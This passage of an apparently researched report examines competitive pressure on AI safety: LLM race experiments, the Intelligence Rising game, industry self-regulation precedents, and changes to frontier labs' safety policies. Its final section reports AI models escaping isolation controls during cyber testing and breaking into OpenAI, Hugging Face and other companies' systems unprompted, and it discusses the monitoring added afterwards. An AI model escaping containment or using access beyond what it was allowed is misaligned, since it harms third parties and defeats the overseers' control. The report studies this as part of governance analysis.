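Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. Retelling the same game as a different story sometimes changed Qwen's play, depending on which of two meaningless letters stood for Safe. The researchers also tested five of the seven models with different descriptions of the company's executive. Changing the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, although people's own attitudes to risk had made no measurable difference.

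The new study also doesn't independently confirm the human results, because it used data from the same 338 people. Recalculating the original regression gave nearly identical coefficients, which shows that the arithmetic was right, but any pattern that arose by chance in the first analysis would appear again in the second.

Two of the models were also tested in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16% of moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. Theoretical models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and these results can't settle the question.

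### Role-playing the race

Players can make agreements in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about developing advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented the US and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country.

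Each turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and divides its research effort. It can keep its decisions secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a final roll determines whether the system is safe, and the odds depend partly on earlier safety research.

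The players knew more about AI than the participants in the online race. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in at least 25 games these people were the majority. Four games took place at AI companies.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams agreed to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly in only a "few" games, without giving an exact number. Even after teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose not to.

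Agreements failed for several reasons. Teams often began negotiating only when one was about to finish, which left too little time to find terms both governments could accept. Some companies promised to wait for safety research but continued in secret. A team could suddenly catch up with the leader by stealing research. In some games the trailing side attacked because it feared what the winner would do with the technology. A change of US president could also end the trust an agreement depended on.

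Teams that played companies often told governments how much safety mattered while neglecting it in their own research. They also tried to get governments to pay for safety work, so that no company would have to bear the cost alone. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of an immediate safety concern, even though many players knew the arguments for caution. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and the facilitators thought this had often prevented a catastrophe in the game.

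These reports are much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for the rest. They also discussed the games among themselves, so their accounts aren't independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

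The rules encourage some of the results. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and the designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, which leaves less time to negotiate. Asking a team in private whether it wants to break a treaty may also suggest the idea. Because the facilitators made cheating harder when teams had put more work into verification, the games aren't independent evidence that verification works. In the last minutes of a game, players may also take risks with an imaginary world that they would refuse in real life.

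The games are more useful for identifying possible failures that simpler experiments leave out. In the online race, a player always knew what the rival had done in the previous round and could not attack it or steal its progress. In Intelligence Rising, a company that kept its promise could still lose its lead through theft or face a rival that had never stopped. The facilitators thought the best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on thorough checks before anyone was close to winning.

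## Have other industries kept rivals to a safety standard?

Other groups of rivals have tried to keep to shared standards. Their experience matters because experiments and role-playing games can't show whether real rivals would keep an agreement for years. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments in genetic engineering. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their reactors. American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989. American securities brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that a government agency oversees.

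| | Who took part | What anyone checked | What a breach cost | What the state stood ready to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' pause | Researchers worldwide, by choice | Nothing, though publishing would reveal a breach | Reputation | Little at first; its main research funder wrote rules in 1976 |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members of a trade association | Mostly companies' reports on themselves | Expulsion in theory | Enforce environmental law, but not the code |
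| INPO | Every operator of a nuclear plant | The plants, through visits and data | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | Shut a plant down |
| FINRA | Brokers that deal with the public, by law | Records and conduct | Fines, suspension, loss of the business | Change the rules or punish firms itself |

### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself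 inside bacteria.

The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, yet nobody is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed to replace the pause with a safety standard. Most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

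The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. The guidelines didn't bind companies spending their own money, and Congress didn't pass bills that would have covered everyone.

One of the first known breaches of the guidelines happened during a race. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with other laboratories to isolate the gene for rat insulin. It used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the breach became public and the Senate held a hearing.

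The biologists of 1974 had much less reason to cheat than an AI company has. Their pause lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. Scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause in secret would have had to reveal the breach to get credit for the results. An AI company can benefit from a model it keeps secret by using it to speed up its own research.

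The timing also helped, since Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, opened in April 1976, more than a year after the Asilomar meeting. Joshua Greene's hope of setting expectations before anyone has a strong incentive to ignore them fits biology in 1975 better than AI, where rivals now have billions of dollars at stake.

### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident hurt the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, responded with a safety programme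 called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

The code listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large the reduction should be, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

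A code like this may attract heavy polluters, because they have the most to gain from the association's good name. Once they join, they may face less pressure to improve.

To see whether this had happened, King and Lenox used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported. They scored each company by averaging the results across its plants.

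Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others of the same size and type. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant amount. A stricter test, which compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, also suggested slower improvement, but the result was not statistically significant. Only a few dozen companies joined or left in those years, so this test could easily miss a real effect.

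King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Other things being equal, the yearly improvement in non-members' emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report great progress even though improvement was accelerating more among companies outside the programme.

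These results give no sign that members improved faster because of the code. They also don't prove that joining made companies worse. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier, and the statistical models explain little of the variation between companies.

The code may have done better at preventing accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reviews two later studies of the programme's early years. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but had fewer accidents. An accident can stop production and injure a company's own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A voluntary code may work better where a company already has its own reasons to be careful. However, the paper's own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no significant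 reduction in accidents.

### Adding outside inspectors

In 1996 the association introduced visits by reviewers from other companies, but these were not audits and didn't identify breaches of regulations. Two years later a campaign group phoned members' plants and found that only a quarter were willing and able to give information the code required them to share. The association then made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

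Third-party certification looks like the remedy that King and Lenox recommended, but it had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

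One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a company could have good procedures on paper, pass its audit and emit as much as before. By 2002, government rules also covered much of what was in the code, which left less for certification to add.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Without the same figures for non-members, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the programme.

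### Why one reactor's accident threatens them all

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the operators of other reactors feared that a second accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States. Rees's 1994 study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from that shared danger. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the operators took the unusual step of overseeing the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) while giving it ample authority to press them for changes.

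About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other plants visits each site, watches people work and compares what it sees with written objectives. Between visits, INPO collects data on everything from single components to a plant's power output. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an American Nuclear Society interview, operators can compare their plants with the rest of the industry, and INPO writes up any serious gap as an area for improvement.

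INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It shares the grades with the chief executives of all the operators but not with the public, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. The Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this private criticism and the involvement of chief executives, and explicitly not to federal authority or costly penalties.

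King and Lenox put more weight on the regulator. They note that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They also cite Rees's later description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO's pressure works best with a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was still failing, and its two most senior executives soon left.

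Insurance adds another penalty. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all other reactors must share the cost. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. "Suicide pact" seems exaggerated, because in 1979 the law limited each reactor's share to $5 million per accident, far less than the operators would have lost if the whole industry had collapsed.

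It is hard to measure how much safer INPO made the plants. According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and over 90% by the late 2000s. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably better run, but running time doesn't directly measure the risk of a meltdown. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. And since every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

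Some critics thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied too much on the nuclear industry. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

INPO had an advantage over the chemical association because most electricity companies in the 1980s sold power at regulated prices within their own territories. A company that skimped on safety couldn't use the savings to take customers from a careful one, so the payoff for cutting corners alone was low, in the terms of the two games at the start of this report. Operators could also let inspectors from other plants see how they worked, since those plants weren't competing for their customers.

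### Brokers with a supervisor

Securities brokers do compete for customers, which makes them more like AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies were exploring the model of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, in September 2026.

In 1938, Congress authorised brokers to regulate themselves under government supervision. Their self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), took its present form in 2007 and now oversees more than 3,000 firms. With few exceptions, a broker that deals with the public must belong to it. Its members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

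*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works and argues for an AI version. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. FINRA drafts its own rules but submits them to the SEC, which can add to them or delete parts. Once in force, the rules bind members like law.

FINRA's examiners inspect members' records and investigate complaints. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A broker expelled from FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public, whereas a chemical company expelled from Responsible Care would have lost the use of a logo and its membership in a trade association.

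The SEC has had to discipline the industry body it supervises. In 1996 it found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had coordinated to keep trading costs high for investors, and that FINRA's predecessor, which owned the market, had failed to enforce its rules against them. The SEC censured the predecessor and made it give outsiders a larger role in its governance.

Critics still object to giving a private body so much power. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cautiously supports the idea for AI, but cites an earlier Examiner article that described such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. FINRA's record is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because its rules mainly protect investors from fraud and bad advice. An examiner can check a broker's trades against a written rule, but there is no agreed test for whether a new AI model is safe.

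### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially. INPO and FINRA do both. Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005 with no measurable benefit, which suggests that inspections do little if they cover only procedures and failure has few consequences.

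AI developers already face some threat of government action. According to Thomas, when Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The threat of more interventions may push companies to accept a common standard. But the government didn't tie these restrictions to a standard, so AI companies can't count on good conduct to protect them, whereas nuclear operators had a much better idea of what would get a plant closed.

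Inspection would also be harder to arrange. INPO borrows experts from other plants, but an AI developer would be unlikely to want a rival's engineers examining its unreleased models. Thomas proposes a permanent inspection staff and estimates that a good AI engineer is paid about $1 million a year. Staff from member companies would help draft rules instead. He would also have the inspectors test models that a developer uses only internally. Otherwise, a company could keep racing on its internal models while its released models met the standard.

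Frontier developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since a disaster at one company could bring severe restrictions on all of them. A smaller failure might instead send customers to a rival. The fear was also strongest after an accident. INPO was created after Three Mile Island, and Responsible Care after Bhopal. Of the four groups, only the biologists acted before a disaster or scandal, and they had the least to lose by delaying their work. An AI agreement reached only after a catastrophe might be too late.

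Brokers compete and still have a common standard, but it depends on compulsory membership in an industry body and supervision by the SEC, which has legal powers. Voluntary membership was enough for nuclear operators because they hardly competed and a regulator could already close their plants. AI developers compete at least as hard as brokers and, without a new law, have no equivalent of the SEC.

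Because there are only a few frontier developers, they are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, and a company that refuses to take part is easy to identify. But FINRA can expel a firm without disturbing the market, while shutting out a leading AI developer would cut off millions of users and strengthen its remaining rivals. A regulator might hesitate to do that, and the developer would know it. Lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, would be easier to impose. Thomas expects the industry body to handle these, while the government, with its limited budget and staff, concentrates on major violations that call for suspensions or large fines.

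## Has competition led AI developers to weaken safety measures?

AI developers have no equivalent of the SEC overseeing them, so they might well cut corners on safety under competition. It is difficult to show that they have, because nobody can observe how the same company would behave without rivals.

A convincing case needs evidence of three things. The company must have dropped or shortened a safety measure. A rival's conduct, or the fear of it, must have been a cause. And there must be a plausible account of what the company would have done otherwise, because companies also shorten tests when the tests improve, and rewrite policies that work badly. The main cases meet these requirements to different degrees:

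| Case | Did a safety measure weaken? | Did rivals cause it? | What would have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Testing time fell, but OpenAI denies that quality did | Press reports suggest so, without documents | Automation might have shortened the tests anyway |
| Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | The report came three weeks after the model | Competition sped up releases, but may not have delayed the report | Unknown |
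| xAI's late report on Grok 4, 2025 | The report came six weeks after the model | No direct evidence | xAI might have been late anyway |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Anthropic dropped it in writing | Partly, by Anthropic's own account | Anthropic says it would still delay if it had a clear lead |
| Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No known use so far | Rivals' conduct is the condition for using them | Safeguards would not depend on rivals |

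Outsiders learn about decisions inside these companies mostly from leaks and company publications, so there may be clearer cases that aren't public.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter and found that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

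A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods. This is partly plausible, because a program can put thousands of prepared questions to a model in a few hours, and a small update needs less examination than an advance as large as GPT-4. But automated tests are best at finding dangers people have already thought of.

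The evidence that competition caused the shorter tests is weaker. City AM describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but neither it nor the other summaries cite a decision to shorten a specific test because of a particular rival. Competition grew and automated testing improved between 2023 and 2025, so comparing the two years can't separate their effects.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster as part of an effort to keep up with the industry. Her statement is unusually direct evidence that competition sped up Google's releases, but it doesn't show that competition delayed the safety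 report, since Google might have published the report later for any model it considered experimental.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report and published one on 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public, and an adviser to xAI answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Because xAI had published little about safety before, we can't compare its conduct under pressure with an earlier, more careful period. The criticism does show that rivals can impose a small penalty on one another's reputations, though they also have a commercial reason to make a competitor look careless.

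A company that reports its safety tests late may have tested enough, but the delay still harms cooperation. Rivals can't tell whether the testing was adequate, and tests they don't know about give them no reason to trust the company.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More dangerous models would need stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safeguards they required. It also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

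In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It wrote in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not consider a danger from its own models acceptable just because other companies' language models posed the same danger.

The role of rivals then grew from one version to the next:

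| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | How a rival's conduct could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If it could not meet the required safeguards, even with temporary measures | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones |
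| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if every relevant rival had strong safeguards and its own were weaker | Without a clear lead, one careless rival was enough to remove the promise |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in version 3.0 | As in version 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too |

The exception in version 2.2, in another footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to that risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

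Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, went further by dropping the general promise to pause. Anthropic now described AI safety as a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

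Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account it was not reacting to anything a rival had done. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competition. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't rule out a serious risk, but the results didn't prove there was one. Governments had also moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness. Finally, one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

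That last difficulty would exist even if Anthropic had no rivals. But a company without rivals could wait until it was able to protect its model. When there are rivals, how much a company loses by waiting depends on what they do in the meantime.

The new policy contains the best evidence of what Anthropic would do under less pressure. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader of a race with public capabilities behaves in much the same way, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

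Anthropic also promises to match its rivals' safety, delaying if necessary, when there is strong evidence that every developer with highly capable models can make a strong case for their safety. This is the right strategy in an assurance game. However, neither promise applies in a close race where even one leading developer is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Both also require evidence about rivals that Anthropic says it will often lack.

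The case therefore meets the first requirement, since Anthropic dropped a written promise, and comes close to meeting the third. On the second, Anthropic named the competitive pressure it expected as one of several causes. The promise concerned future models, and Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving its existing safeguards. Calling this corner-cutting is reasonable if a commitment counts as a safety measure, but there is no evidence that it made any particular model less safe.

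Earlier changes to the policy are weaker cases. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, records that Anthropic doubled the time between routine tests from three months to six in October 2024, because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at the third level, the same month it first put that level's safeguards into effect. Its stated reason was that such insiders added little to the risks this level was meant to control, though the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard in order to meet it. The changelog doesn't tie any of these changes to a rival.

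### What Anthropic put in its place

Critics of the new policy have a strong argument about shared risk. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. If one company stops, that falls only to 7.8%, so each can truthfully claim that its own contribution is small. But if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 9.6%.

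Version 3.0 includes some protection against this reasoning. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and state when it considers the absolute risk to be high, even if its own share is low. If it decides to go ahead in large part because its share is small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, must approve the report. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

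These rules may make a bad decision more visible, but they don't forbid it. Anthropic will also grade itself on the public goals in its new safety plan, which it says are "not hard commitments". Chemical companies likewise assessed their own progress in the early years of Responsible Care, though Anthropic publishes much more detail.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about the limits of a promise than to make one it might not keep. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise that everyone expects a company to abandon gives its rivals no reason to hold back, but abandoning it publicly signals to them that holding back may not be worthwhile.

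Anthropic has also revised the definition of "highly capable", on which its remaining promises to delay depend. In version 3.0, a model reached this level if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The July 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are doing much of the work and progress would be far slower without them. There may be good technical reasons for this, but it means that heavy automation of AI research will not by itself trigger the promises.

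Competition initially strengthened safety policies. Within months of the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top". The episode suggests that rivals will copy a safeguard when it is affordable. Anthropic says its third level of safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it expects higher levels to be much harder to meet alone.

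### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could cause severe harm. Such a clause lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without a comparable one. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

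Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a rival to have released anything dangerous.

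All three companies relied on the argument that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, a company that withholds it loses customers and influence without making the public much safer. The argument is strongest for safeguards against misuse, because a criminal can switch to the less protected model. It is much weaker for safeguards against accidents inside a company, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make such an accident less harmful.

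Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and cites Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Critics also objected that the same update made mandatory tests for the spread of disinformation voluntary. The Decoder noted that the update appeared shortly after the reports of shortened testing. The timing is suggestive, but the clause can't have caused cuts that came before it.

Under such clauses, one developer's weak safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs. Suppose three companies keep their safeguards at 8 on a scale of 10, and a newcomer releases a comparable model with safeguards at 3. A company that only has to be more careful than the newcomer may drop to 4. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased, and the newcomer has already raised the baseline risk against which it measures any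 increase.

The clauses can also be defended as threats, like the threat of renewed racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a developer announces that it will relax its safeguards when a rival does, the rival has less to gain from relaxing its own. But such a threat works only on a rival that wants the restraint to continue. It also makes every careful company's conduct depend on the least careful one, which may never have agreed to anything.

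Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is publicly known to have used its clause. The clauses therefore show that these companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that competition has already weakened them.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise in 2018, when it pledged to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI and help it instead. The pledge is in the company's Charter, which leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In the Oxford model's terms, OpenAI would act as if its enmity towards such a project were zero, which would remove its reason to cut safety to win.

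OpenAI would decide for itself whether its promise to help a rival had been triggered. It would have to estimate the rival's chances of building AGI without seeing its unreleased models, agree that the rival's values were compatible with its own, and accept that it was behind. If OpenAI believed it would finish first, it would not have to help anyone. The promise is also unclear about a close race, in which several companies might each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

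There is no public record of OpenAI treating the condition as met. The closest event was in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and then approached Anthropic about a merger, which Dario Amodei declined. But the board made that approach during a crisis over who should lead OpenAI, and it didn't announce that Anthropic was close to AGI. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, later wrote that the promise seemed "mostly to be unrealistic". He also recalled one other attempt to find an alternative to racing, which did not succeed.

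The condition is so vague that it would be hard to accuse OpenAI of breaking this promise, and a rival could never have relied on it.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers stopped or delayed work on safety grounds despite intense competition. Most of the pauses followed security incidents. In the best known, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

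Some of the work that stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

| What the company stopped | What came before | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal work on its Astra model, from 7 August | Tests suggesting that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities | Work could restart once it met stricter security rules |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, in August | The Hugging Face breach and the Astra tests | The pause lasted two weeks |
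| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning, in August | Its models breached three companies' systems during evaluations | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, in September | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model failed safety and alignment tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

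Meta is another example, though less is known about it. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

The clearest evidence of restraint under competition would be a company that held back before any incident while its rivals carried on, and was significantly worse off as a result. The training pauses don't fit this well, because a company whose agents have just broken into another company's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, and would probably have them even without competitors. The nuclear and chemical industries likewise set up their safety programmes after an accident.

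OpenAI said the August changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The pause in work on Astra partly supports this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the breach and the evidence about Astra as separate developments, and the threshold for critical cyber capabilities was part of a policy OpenAI first published in 2023. A rule written in advance seems to have had some effect here.

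The rule might have been weaker without pressure from employees. According to Saunders, the first draft of the policy didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was at the critical level. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues, many of whom have since left, argued for a commitment not to release such a model unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed.

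The extra monitoring in OpenAI's new safeguards requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If so, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same chips. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that the affected work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

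The higher spending indicates that, before the breach, OpenAI was monitoring less than it later thought necessary. Competition may have been the reason, but OpenAI may also not have realized it needed more monitoring, since it acknowledged that its assumptions about safety had not been strong enough. Nobody has published evidence that it considered the stronger monitoring earlier and rejected it to keep up with a rival.

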